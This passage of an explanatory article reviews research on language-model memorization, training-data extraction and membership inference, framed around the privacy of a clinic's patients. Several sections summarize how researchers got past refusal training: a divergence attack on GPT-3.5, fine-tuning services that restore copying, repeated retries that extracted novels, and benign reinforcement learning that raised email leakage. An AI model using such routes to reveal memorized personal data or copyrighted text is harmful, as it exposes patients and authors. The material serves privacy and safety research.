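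All of these experiments used email addresses, and some of the recoveries may be lucky guesses. A model that sees more people called John will produce more addresses that start with "john". But Schwarzschild and colleagues found a similar effect with random four-digit codes, which no model can guess from a name. They ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them and turned the true code's rank r into a score called exposure:

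exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(r)

The exposure score is about 13.3 if the true code ranks first and about 1 if it ranks in the middle. It can therefore detect memorization too weak to show up in the model's answers. Codes that appeared twice in training had clearly raised exposure when other planted codes appeared up to 64 times, but when all the planted codes appeared only twice, their exposure was no higher than that of codes the model had never seen. A test of one version of a model may therefore be weak evidence about the next version, even for people whose own data hasn't changed.

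### Memorization in later training stages

Developers often collect the examples for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from real users, so these examples can be as private as pre-training data. *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2025) compared memorization across training stages in a small Google model that completes code. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a reward model on people's choices. The study counted an example as memorized only if the trained model nearly reproduced it and a control model that had never seen it did not.

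| How the developer used the examples | Share memorized |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on them directly | 17.6% |
| Training the reward model on them | 0.9% |
| As prompts in reinforcement learning | under 0.5% |

The reward model outputs only a score for each answer, which carries little information about the examples used to train it. With identity preference optimization (IPO), a method related to DPO that trains directly on people's choices, two other Google models memorized 18.2% and 19.5% of the same kind of example. The benefit of reinforcement learning therefore comes from the separate reward model, which neither IPO nor DPO uses.

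Reinforcement learning did not reliably remove what a model had already memorized. Of 319 examples memorized during fine-tuning, 43% to 47% remained memorized afterwards. Pappu and colleagues also planted invented file paths containing people's names, which the fine-tuned model reproduced in 54.8% of its completions. After reinforcement learning, the figure was still 54.8% with a strong drift penalty but fell to 12.6% with a very weak one. The experiment rewarded good code and did not penalize revealing names, so refusal training might suppress such outputs more, but the drift penalty would limit that suppression in the same way.

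In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) recovered post-training examples from models whose developers had published the data. They gave OLMo 2, one of these models, only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model wrote both a question and a reply, and many of these closely resembled examples from its fine-tuning data. Few were exact copies, and the researchers found at least ten times as many matches when they compared meaning instead of exact wording.

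A loose match is much less useful for personal data. A math problem with different answer options is still recognizably the same problem, but a phone number with two different digits belongs to somebody else. The findings on reinforcement learning are more worrying for personal data, because a second model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, reproduced some of its training questions word for word. This fits with the low rates that Pappu and colleagues found, since even half a percent of a large training set is a lot of examples. To use the method, a user must control the markers that separate turns, which providers of closed models don't normally allow.

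### Memorized or guessed?

A model that produces someone's email address may not have memorized it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) recommends checking with a negative control, which means running the same test on text the model can't have seen, such as a book published after its training.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that most reported leaks of email addresses and phone numbers are guesses based on hints in the prompt. They measured the hints by finding the longest string of characters shared by the prompt and the private detail, and dividing its length by the length of the detail. For email addresses, they scored the parts before and after the @ sign separately and took a weighted average. The prompt "The email of Anna Berg is" scores 92% for annaberg@gmail.com,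 because it contains all of "annaberg" and the word "email" supplies four of the five letters in "gmail".

Researchers tested three multilingual models, with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, on names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages, all taken from a public web collection used to train the models. In the verbatim test, each prompt was the 100 tokens preceding the detail. The largest model completed 527 email addresses, or 1.08%, and 118 phone numbers, or 0.23%.

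Nearly all of these successes came from prompts that contained strong hints. The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses that the model got right and 0.50 for the others. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or an extension that differed by only one or two digits. When the researchers counted only prompts with little overlap, the success rate fell to nearly zero in every language.

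Prompts that gave only a name, or a name and one other detail, did even worse. The largest model produced the right email address for 0.06% of these prompts, and most of those were Gmail addresses based on the person's name. The few phone numbers it got right were all Russian, and their digits also appeared in the person's email address.

The most convincing evidence is a negative control in which Luo and colleagues repeated the verbatim and name-based tests on 16,826 records that were not in the training data. At each level of overlap, the largest model did about as well on these as on the training records. If memorization had contributed much to its successes, it would have done better on the training records. They also found strong overlap behind GPT-J's successes on the Enron emails, which many earlier studies had used.

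These results weaken any study that counts correct email addresses without checking for hints. The 20% that Subramani and colleagues found probably includes some guesses, which would help to explain why the rate for phone numbers was so much lower. The results also lower the estimated risk to the people concerned. If a model derives an address from a name, an attacker could have made the same guess without the model, and the model's answer is not evidence that the address is real.

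The largest model still completed one Belarusian email address that had no overlap with the prompt and one English phone number with an overlap of only 0.20. Such cases barely affect an average, but a guarantee would have to cover those two people as well. Strong overlap doesn't rule out memorization, since a model can memorize an address that is also easy to guess.

In a further test, the models received generic requests for lists of email addresses or phone numbers. The largest model produced 2,074 phone numbers that matched the training data, about 0.3% of those it generated. Luo and colleagues consider this negligible. Some matches are probably coincidences, since the model generated hundreds of thousands of numbers and the training data contained many.

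In the tests with hints, Luo and colleagues took only one greedy answer per prompt. Hayes and colleagues found about seven times as much memorized text in one model when they allowed repeated sampling. Luo and colleagues tested no model with more than 13 billion weights, and memorization tends to grow with size. They also left out fine-tuning, where small datasets and repetition make memorization more likely.

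Guessing also does not explain how models recover details that no prompt hints at, such as the random codes of Schwarzschild and colleagues. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) tested a model on 100 invented customer records, each of which had appeared three times in its training data. When asked for a record, the model gave the correct email address, phone number and account ID together in 77% to 79% of cases. Researchers attacking models trained to refuse have also used invented addresses to check for guessing.

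## Extracting training data from models trained to refuse

Most experiments on memorization described so far used base models, or models that researchers had fine-tuned themselves. Commercial chatbots have also had refusal training, and in ordinary use they rarely repeat their training data. Refusal training may have removed the memorized text from the weights, or only made that text less likely to come out. Several teams have tried to find out which by extracting training data from models that normally withhold it. They got past refusals with unusual inputs, with many variations of the same request, or by training the model further.

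### An apparent cure

The first large test took place in late 2023 and early 2024, on models that are now long out of date. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) began with GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT used at the time. They could send it messages but had no access to its weights. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so they compared the model's output with nine terabytes of text from four public training sets. They counted output as copied if at least 50 tokens in a row (about 38 words) matched this collection exactly. This method missed copied text that wasn't in the collection, so their figures are minimums.

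Researchers first prompted nine open base models with random five-token excerpts from Wikipedia until each had generated a billion tokens. Between 0.09% and 1.4% of those tokens belonged to passages copied from training data. When GPT-3.5 generated 50 million tokens under the same conditions, the figure was 0.02%.

On that evidence, it seemed that either GPT-3.5 had memorized very little or alignment had removed what it had memorized. But larger models tend to memorize more, and GPT-3.5 performed too well to be a small model. The team therefore ran the test on a similar OpenAI model trained to follow instructions but not to act as a chatbot. At least 0.85% of its output was copied text, about 40 times as much as for GPT-3.5.

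This comparison was suggestive but not conclusive, because the researchers could only presume that the two models were about the same size. It also didn't isolate the effect of refusals. A base model continues a snippet of Wikipedia text, while a chatbot replies to it, so the chat format alone may explain part of the gap.

The ordinary test extracted almost no training text from GPT-3.5, even though the model's weights held a lot of it. An attack that made the model stop behaving like a chatbot recovered 27,171 different passages for $200 in fees. The longest, a website's terms of service, ran to more than 4,000 characters. About 93% of the passages appeared only once in the output, which suggests that a bigger budget would have turned up many more.

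The attack was much less effective on other models, and it didn't work on GPT-4. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro strayed from its task in 44% of 3,750 answers, but only 0.35% of the tokens in those answers were copied, and they came from 23 documents. By the time the paper came out, the attack no longer worked on ChatGPT either.

### Fine-tuning as a way around refusals

Nasr and colleagues then tried fine-tuning, which OpenAI sells as a service. A customer uploads examples, and OpenAI trains a private copy of the model on them. The customer never sees the weights, and the chatbot everyone else uses doesn't change. The team used 1,000 examples to make the model continue text again instead of holding a conversation. In one version the examples were ordinary documents from the Pile, and in the other they were passages the first attack had extracted. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 cost about $3. For GPT-4, the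 team had special research access.

| Model | Copied share of output before | After fine-tuning on ordinary documents | After fine-tuning on extracted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% |
| Llama 2 Chat (70 billion weights) | 0.00% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

These percentages are shares of the models' output, not of the training data they had memorized. GPT-3.5 starts at 0.08% here instead of 0.02% because this was a separate, smaller test with 1,000 prompts. The researchers excluded passages that appeared in the fine-tuning examples, so the copied text must have come from earlier training.

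The formula for ideal refusal training helps explain why so little fine-tuning can have such a large effect. If refusal training only scales down the probability of a memorized answer, later training can scale it back up without teaching the model the answer again.

Fine-tuning recovered much less from Llama 2. The base version, which had no chat training, copied 4.11% of its output from training data, and fine-tuning the chat version restored only about a third of that rate. Nasr and colleagues suggest that more memorized text was still in the weights but was harder to extract. Chat training might also have erased some of it, and their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

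When one attack fails to extract training data, a better one may succeed. *Retracing the Past* (Ko, Billa and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on two later models, made with access to their weights. It reached extraction rates of up to 18.8% on Llama 3 Instruct (70 billion weights) and 10.6% on Llama 3.1 Instruct (8 billion), compared with 2.8% and 1.0% for the earlier fine-tuning method.

Fine-tuning also let Nasr and colleagues target particular documents. They gave GPT-3.5 the beginnings of passages extracted by the first attack but left out of the fine-tuning data. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for more than 75% of these passages. It did the same for about 4% of excerpts from published books, though some of those books may never have been in the training data.

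### Why ordinary use reveals so little

A model can leak little training data in ordinary use without refusal training. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared the training data that three base models can reproduce with what they do reproduce when nobody is trying to extract it. The largest model was OLMo 3, with 32 billion weights. The developers of all three had published their training data, so the researchers could check every answer against all of it.

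At most 0.03% of the answers to everyday sentences were complete copies of 50 tokens or more, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% when the prompt was the first 50 tokens of a training document. None of these models had learned to refuse. Everyday sentences presumably cause fewer leaks because they seldom resemble the text that comes before a memorized passage. A company that finds few leaks in its chat logs therefore can't assume that refusal training is the reason.

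The models leaked much more in response to some harmless inputs. When given no prompt or a single common word, they reproduced about as much training text as under attack, or more, in three of the four combinations of model and training data. Most of this text was software licenses, code and templates that occur many times in training data. A user is unlikely to come across one patient's phone number this way, but as Barmina and colleagues point out, a low rate of reproduction in ordinary use doesn't show that a model can't generate a given document.

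### Whole novels from commercial models

Commercial models had much stronger safeguards by 2025. Between mid-August and mid-September of that year, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract 13 novels from four of these models, as they report in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They had the same access as any paying developer, so they could send messages and read the answers but couldn't see weights or probabilities. In the main experiments, they supplied a sentence or two from the start of each book, and the model had to produce the rest.

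They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost word for word and came in the right order. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the extraction run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
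| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok continued the book when asked. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers needed 258 attempts to get Claude to start and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 then refused again at the end of the first chapter. Its refusals made extraction harder.

The rest of the book may still have been in the weights, however. In a second experiment on GPT-4.1, the team supplied the first sentence of every chapter, retried after refusals, and recovered more text. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later complied with an identical one.

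As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. None of the models could continue it or *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that could have been in their training data. Either the models hadn't memorized the 2012 novel or this method couldn't extract it.

Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, even though Ahmed and colleagues had mostly chosen books that another model, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorized heavily. Only Claude reproduced any books almost in full. It did this with four books, two of them still in copyright. Ahmed and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the models, because they used different settings for each one and mostly reported the run that recovered the most. They informed the four companies in September 2025, and 90 days later the method still worked on some of the systems.

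### Fine-tuning on one author to recover others

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, recovered passages from books without supplying any of the books' opening text. They used paid services to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn a plot summary into a finished passage, as a company might well do to build a writing assistant. In the main experiment, all the fine-tuning passages came from Haruki Murakami's books. The researchers then gave the models plot summaries of 51 books by 32 other authors.

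Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o followed the summaries in its own words and never copied more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning on Murakami, the models reproduced long passages by other authors, including one of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had about the same effect. When the fine-tuning data were computer-written stories, which can't have been in the original training data, GPT-4o produced almost no long copied passages. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on real books restores a model's access to text it has already memorized.

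They also compared different stages of a single model, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta has published both as a base model and as a version trained to follow instructions. They generated 100 answers for each excerpt and measured coverage, the share of a book's words that fall within a matching run of at least five words in any of the answers. Coverage reached 92% in the base model, was between 10.5% and 24.5% in the instruction-trained version, and rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after fine-tuning on Murakami. If the measure is sound, most of the memorized text survived the instruction training that had seemed to remove it.

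A. Feder Cooper, who also worked on the Nasr and Ahmed studies, disputes this measure in a detailed critique, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper wrote it in response to questions about the study from people suing, or considering suing, over copyright. Cooper argues that five words is far too short, since the usual minimum is 50 tokens and writers often produce common five-word phrases by chance. The summaries were also half as long as the original excerpts and followed the same order, so a good model could rebuild short phrases from the words in them. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though the model had copied no run of more than 20 words from the corresponding excerpt.

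Liu and colleagues ran no negative control on books published after the models were trained. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) shows how misleading a test can be without one. An earlier method had apparently shown that a model had memorized a hockey player's famous quotation, but the same method also succeeded with a similar remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

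The experiment with computer-written stories is open to a similar objection. In the abstract they published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Liu and colleagues call the result "near-zero extraction", but GPT-4o still covered 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*, which would have counted as nearly a fifth of the book in the main experiment. Cooper also points out that Gemini and DeepSeek copied runs of 64 and 90 words from that novel after the same fine-tuning, so computer-written text did bring out some memorized passages.

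Figures in a later version of the study help to settle the dispute. Average coverage for the 51 books was 48.5%, but 77% of the covered words came from runs of five to nine words. Runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6% of the covered words, or about 3% of the average book. A few books had much more of their text reproduced in long runs. GPT-4o, for example, reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words. Liu and colleagues also estimated the effect of chance by comparing each book with answers written for unrelated books, which gave a coverage of 11%. This doesn't fully answer Cooper's objection, because summaries of an unrelated book could not have supplied the test book's phrases.

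The long passages are much stronger evidence of memorization. About 40% of the runs of more than 20 words that GPT-4o copied came from a different part of the book than the summary described, so the model could hardly have produced them by rearranging the summary's words. Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine extraction and that fine-tuning can bring out memorized text. The experiments therefore show that training on one author's work can restore word-for-word recall of other authors' work, but for most books the amount recalled is far below the 85% to 90% that the abstract reports as the maximum. The coverage figures for Llama have the same weakness, although its base model also produced a run of 2,680 words, which can't be a coincidence.

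The method is also expensive. Cooper estimates that the answers from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500. Assembling the answers into a book would require already having a copy of it.

### Training on trivia and leaking email addresses

In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (August 2026), Zhang and Mireshghallah tested whether harmless training could make models reveal more of the email addresses they had memorized. They used real addresses from the Enron emails and three models with published weights that had already been instruction-trained.

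The researchers first removed every email address that follows from its owner's name by a common rule, such as first name, dot, last name. They then picked 200 people whose addresses remained. They asked each model for each person's address in five wordings, sampled ten answers per prompt, and counted only exact matches. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on 1,052 factual questions with answers from Wikipedia and no email addresses. An answer earned the full reward if it contained the correct fact and a small reward if it was wrong. The training included no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

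| Model | Share of the 200 addresses recovered | Real addresses listed without a name in the prompt | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.005 → 0.050 | 0 → 16 | 86.33% → 81.20% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.050 → 0.135 | 5 → 65 | 12.88% → 7.30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.155 → 0.370 | 50 → 83 | 8.78% → 8.78% |

Training DeepSeek-V3.1 to recall obscure facts raised the number of addresses it revealed from 31 to 74 of the 200, while its refusal rate stayed exactly the same. The model had rarely refused even before this training, so these people had usually been protected by its failure to recall their addresses. A company that checked only the refusal rate before releasing the new version would have noticed no change.

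The models might simply have become more willing to guess. To test this, the researchers invented 100 people with fake Enron addresses and asked the models for those addresses. The models never produced one, before or after training. This rules out some kinds of error, but the fake addresses all had an unusual form, a fragment of a name followed by two digits. A model that guessed using the company's usual address format would never have produced one of them, though it might have guessed some real addresses that the researchers' filter had missed.

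In a second test, the prompt asked for a list of Enron addresses without naming anyone. Zhang and Mireshghallah point out that this gives the model no name from which to work out an address, which was the main way models guessed correctly in Luo and colleagues' experiments. DeepSeek listed 83 real addresses after training, up from 50, and the share of its listed addresses that were real barely changed, from 82.0% to 82.2%. If it had just been guessing more freely, that share would probably have fallen. But the researchers seem to have checked these lists against all the addresses in the emails, including the easily guessed ones, so the model could have remembered that somebody worked at Enron and built the address from the name.

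Together, the two tests make genuine recall the most likely explanation for much of the increase. The size of the increase is less certain, because the researchers tuned the learning rate for each model and reported the point in training at which recall was highest, where ordinary training wouldn't usually stop. The models also trained on something close to the skill being tested. One training question asked for a named person's birthday, which is much like asking for their email address. Reinforcement learning on math problems might have less effect.

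The study covers one collection of emails and one type of data, and it makes no claims about other personal details, other languages or people outside US companies.

### From books to personal records

The clinic patient's phone number is probably not in the weights if it appeared on only one web page. A famous novel is much more likely to be there, because copies and quotations of popular books are all over the web and repetition makes memorization more likely. Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.70) between a book's number of ratings on the review site Goodreads and how much of it the models reproduced. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that earlier estimates of how much training text models memorize range from 0.1% to 10%, and that the memorized text is spread very unevenly.

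Direct evidence on how much personal information these attacks expose is mixed. When Nasr and colleagues made GPT-3.5 drop its chatbot behavior, detection software, which makes some mistakes, found what looked like a phone number or email address in 9.5% of the resulting answers. Fine-tuning brought out more copied text overall, but only four phone numbers or email addresses from GPT-3.5 and two from GPT-4.

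The Enron results don't represent most people's data either. US regulators published the emails during an investigation, and researchers have reused them for two decades, so the addresses have probably appeared in training data many times. In how often they are repeated, they may be more like the text of a popular book than a clinic's records.

Book experiments can also understate the risk to people whose personal information is in the training data. Ahmed and colleagues ignored any match shorter than 100 words, so their method could not detect a leaked phone number. A small share of a long text can also contain a lot of personal information. The 4% of *Harry Potter* extracted from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, which is too little to replace the novel but enough for the names and phone numbers of several hundred patients.

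The attacker also starts with different information. Anyone can look up the first sentence of a novel, but few people know the sentence that came before a patient's number in a training file. Zhang and Mireshghallah's attacker needed at most a name.

None of these studies tested the commercial chatbots on sale at the end of 2026. Their newest commercial models date from 2025, and their newest open model is Qwen3.5-397B. The largest of Zhang and Mireshghallah's three models showed the biggest increase, so larger new models could leak more. But companies may also have improved their safeguards, including output filters.

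The studies also did not test, on private records, what may be the most dangerous sequence for the clinic's patients. A model that the clinic fine-tunes on its own records is especially likely to memorize a phone number. Refusal training could then make the model very unlikely to reveal the number. If the clinic later trained the same model on something unrelated, such as answers about opening hours and insurance, recall might rise again without any change in the refusal rate. The clinic would therefore have to test for this after each round of training.

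## Membership inference: learning who was in the training data

To extract a phone number, an attacker has to get the model to write it out. Someone who already has a record can learn something without that, namely whether the record was in the training data. Researchers call this membership inference. (A similar attack can show whether a document is in the store that a RAG system searches.)

Learning that a man's public blog was in a general web crawl reveals very little about him. But if a clinic that treats only addiction fine-tunes a model on its patients' notes, anyone who can show that his notes were in the training data learns that he was a patient there, even if the model never outputs a word about him. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example, a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work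 against a patient's cancer. An insurer might have a woman's blood results without knowing that she has cancer, and could find out by showing that her results were in the training set.

### How the likelihood ratio attack works

Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a model usually predicts a text slightly better after training on it. The simplest attack computes the model's loss on a record and classifies the record as training data if the loss is below a threshold. This makes many mistakes, because some texts are easier to predict than others for any model. A standard appointment reminder has a low loss whether or not it was in the training data, and a note full of rare drug names may have a high loss even if it was.

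The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, corrects for how hard each record is. The attacker trains many reference models, as similar to the target model as possible and on similar data. Half of them train on the record and half don't. The attacker computes every reference model's loss on the record and fits one bell curve to the losses of each half. The last step is to compute the target model's loss on the record and compare how likely that loss is under the two curves:

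Λ = p(loss | trained with the record) / p(loss | trained without it)

Suppose the reference models that trained on a patient's note have an average loss of 2.0 per token, the others have an average of 2.2, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the target model's loss is 2.0, that result is about 7.4 times as likely for a model that trained on the note as for one that did not. At 1.9 the ratio is about 55, and at 2.1 it is 1, which does not help the attacker decide. The attacker guesses "member" if the ratio is above a chosen threshold.

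### Why there is nothing to refuse

In this attack, the attacker supplies a record and reads the probability the model assigns to each token in it, so there is no request for the model to refuse. A model has to compute token probabilities to produce any text, including a refusal, and anyone who has the weights can read them. Refusal training may change the loss on some records, but an attacker with enough computing power can give the reference models similar training.

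An interface that returns only text is a greater obstacle because it hides the probabilities. The attacker could try to estimate them by sending the beginning of a record many times and counting how often each continuation appears, but a chatbot tends to reply to a text instead of continuing it. Some attacks don't need probabilities. *When Reasoning Leaks Membership* (2026) describes tests for whether a book was in the training data. These tests ask the model multiple-choice questions or have it fill in missing names, then count the correct answers. The paper also introduces attacks that use the reasoning some models display before they answer.

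Membership attacks that rely on asking the model questions can be weak. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 membership attacks, and the two of this kind did no better than guessing. But offering an interface that returns only text is the provider's decision and has nothing to do with refusal training, and it protects nobody once the weights are public. Some products also can't work without reporting probabilities. For example, a doctor who uploads a chest X-ray to a diagnostic program wants to know how likely pneumonia is, such as a 78% chance.

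### How often a positive result is right

At a given threshold, an attack's true positive rate is the share of members it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes all thresholds as the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

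None of these figures gives the chance that a particular positive result is right, because that also depends on how many of the candidates are members. Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%, and someone runs it on 10,000 people:

| Members among the 10,000 | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of positives that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | 50 | 91% |
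| 100 | 10 | 99 | 9% |

The second row is closer to the case of an employer testing everyone in a town where one person in a hundred has been to the clinic. If the false positive rate were 0.1% and the true positive rate stayed the same, about half of the positives would be correct. This is one reason researchers often report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate. An attacker who has seen a man walk into the clinic starts with much higher odds that the man was in the training data.

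Most tests of LiRA have used sets of candidate records in which half were members. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, assumed that at most 10% were. They also trained the target models with standard methods that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely, and they made the attacker choose the threshold without access to the target's training data. Under these conditions, the share of flagged records that were members often fell substantially from nearly 100%. The records flagged at the strictest thresholds also changed a lot when they repeated the training with different random choices, although the ranking of records by likelihood ratio was more stable.

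Jebreel and Sánchez tested programs that classify images and shopping records, not language models, but the arithmetic of base rates is the same for both. According to RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*, the computer scientist Ivan Habernal similarly concluded that membership inference can provide evidence of what was in a language model's training data, but not definitive proof. A wrong result can still hurt someone, since an employer may act on it without knowing how unreliable it is.

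### Large models trained on the web

Attacks on large language models had often done little better than guessing, and it was unclear whether the attacks were too weak or the models leaked too little. LiRA could have settled this, but it requires many reference models, and training even one large model is expensive. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on web text. Each main attack used 128 of them.

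LiRA did better than guessing, but not by much, when the models trained once on an amount of text suited to their size, as is common in large training runs. The highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights, and the largest model had an AUC of only 0.553. Repetition made the attack more successful. A model with 44 million weights had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its data, and 0.744 after two passes over half as much data. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

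The researchers also checked whether the texts that LiRA identified were easy to extract. They took the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for one model, 713 of which were in its training data. Using the probabilistic measure from Hayes's earlier work, they estimated that even the most extractable of these 713 would take about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of extraction. They found no correlation between a text's risk of being identified as training data and its risk of being extracted. A company that fails to extract its training data therefore can't conclude that nobody can tell whose data it used.

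Shi and colleagues' benchmark covers larger models, with up to 32 billion weights, though it doesn't include LiRA with full reference models. The models were versions of OLMo 2 already trained to act as assistants. The best attacks, one of which was among the oldest and simplest, had an average AUC of 0.68. On average, attacks did better on larger models up to 13 billion weights, and results hardly changed after that.

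These averages are lower than those in many earlier tests, which often took members from before 2017 and non-members from after 2023. An attack could do well on such a test by detecting only a text's date. Shi and colleagues matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where they could, by date and quality. A program given only the words of the texts, without access to the model, then did no better than guessing. Without the matching, one attack's AUC on one type of data changed by 0.42.

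The type of data mattered more than the training stage in which it was used. Across the eight most effective attacks, the AUC averaged 0.86 for problems from purpose-built math datasets and 0.59 for everything else. The average for WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations used in fine-tuning, was 0.62. How often the texts appeared in training didn't explain the difference. The benchmark has no medical records, so it doesn't show whether appointment notes in a fixed format would be as easy to detect as math problems.

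The figures on web text are probably low partly because much of it resembles other web text. In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) argue that adding a text to a training set barely changes the model's predictions when the set contains many near-copies of that text. In their experiments, training changed the predictions of image classifiers on individual examples much more than it changed those of language models.

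### Models fine-tuned on a small dataset

A clinic's patient notes are a much smaller dataset than the web, and fine-tuning often makes several passes over the data. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, attacked models fine-tuned under these conditions without training any reference models. They needed only the target model's token probabilities and the base model from before fine-tuning, which is often public.

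The attack looks at the tokens in a record that the fine-tuned model does not rank first. For each one, it measures how much fine-tuning raised or lowered the token's log-probability. The score is the sum of the increases divided by the sum of the decreases. If the model trained on a patient's phone number, some of the correct digits may have moved from eighth place to second. The model still wouldn't output the number when picking the most likely tokens, but the record would get a higher score.

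On GPT-2, an old model with 124 million weights, the attack had an AUC of 0.98 after three passes over encyclopedia text. It found 66.3% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. The method of fine-tuning made a large difference. Many developers use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. These are the results on news articles:

| Model | Members found after full fine-tuning | Members found after LoRA |
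|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

All these figures are at a false positive rate of 1%. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, even the 99.0% attack is right about only half the people it flags, but that still raises each flagged person's chance of being a member from one in a hundred to one in two. The LoRA results are much better for the clinic's patients, but they are averages over thousands of texts, and some patients may be at far greater risk than others.

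### Patients at much higher risk than average

Knolle and colleagues measured the risk for individual patients in a study that *Nature* published in June 2026. They examined diagnostic models, which output probabilities for conditions and write no text. The seven datasets included chest X-rays, mammograms, skin and eye images, heart recordings and emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, and compared the models' confidence on a record depending on whether they had trained on it. This gives an AUC for a single record:

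AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

Here μ_in and σ_in² are the mean and variance of the confidence scores from models that trained on the record, and μ_out and σ_out² are the mean and variance from models that did not. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The formula gives 0.92 for the patient's note in the LiRA example, using the gap in loss instead of confidence. The researchers gave each patient the highest AUC among that patient's records, because identifying one record is enough to identify the patient.

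On average, the attacks did little better than guessing, but in every dataset they succeeded almost every time for a few patients. In the skin dataset, the smallest model exposed nobody at an AUC of 0.95 or more. With larger models and sharper images, the share of patients exposed at that level rose to 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 10. The researchers used training settings tuned for the smallest model throughout, which may have affected the comparison.

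People from groups with few records in the data were often at higher risk. Among the most exposed 1% of emergency department records, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared more than twice as often as in the whole dataset. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed mammograms as in their whole dataset, although the models had learned only to estimate breast density. When few other records resemble a person's record, the model's predictions for it depend more on whether it was in the training data.

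Some emergency patients remained highly exposed even when the attacker had only basic information, such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs, rather than the full record. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that training on a patient's records also shifts a model's predictions for that patient's later records, including some made after the patient's health had changed. This shift could cause a wrong diagnosis even without an attacker.

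Knolle and colleagues also attacked two public chest X-ray models without training any models themselves, using one published model as the reference. The AUCs were 0.61 and 0.65. The members and non-members came from different hospitals, so differences between the hospitals' images may have affected the AUCs. In separate tests, training with differential privacy, which limits how well any such attack can work, reduced the risk to individual patients.

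The study doesn't show that language models expose some patients to the same degree. In Hayes and colleagues' language models, the results for individual texts often flipped between training runs, which would make it harder for an attacker to be certain about one person. But an attacker could be nearly certain about a few people even when the average AUC is 0.68.

### Prompts used in reinforcement learning

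Membership inference can also target the prompts used in reinforcement learning. Suppose the clinic's supplier trains the assistant on real booking requests and rewards it whenever a program confirms that the appointment is correct. Anyone who can show that a woman's request was in the training data learns that she contacted the clinic. This training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, gives the model no fixed answer to memorize, because the model writes its own answers and the program only checks them.

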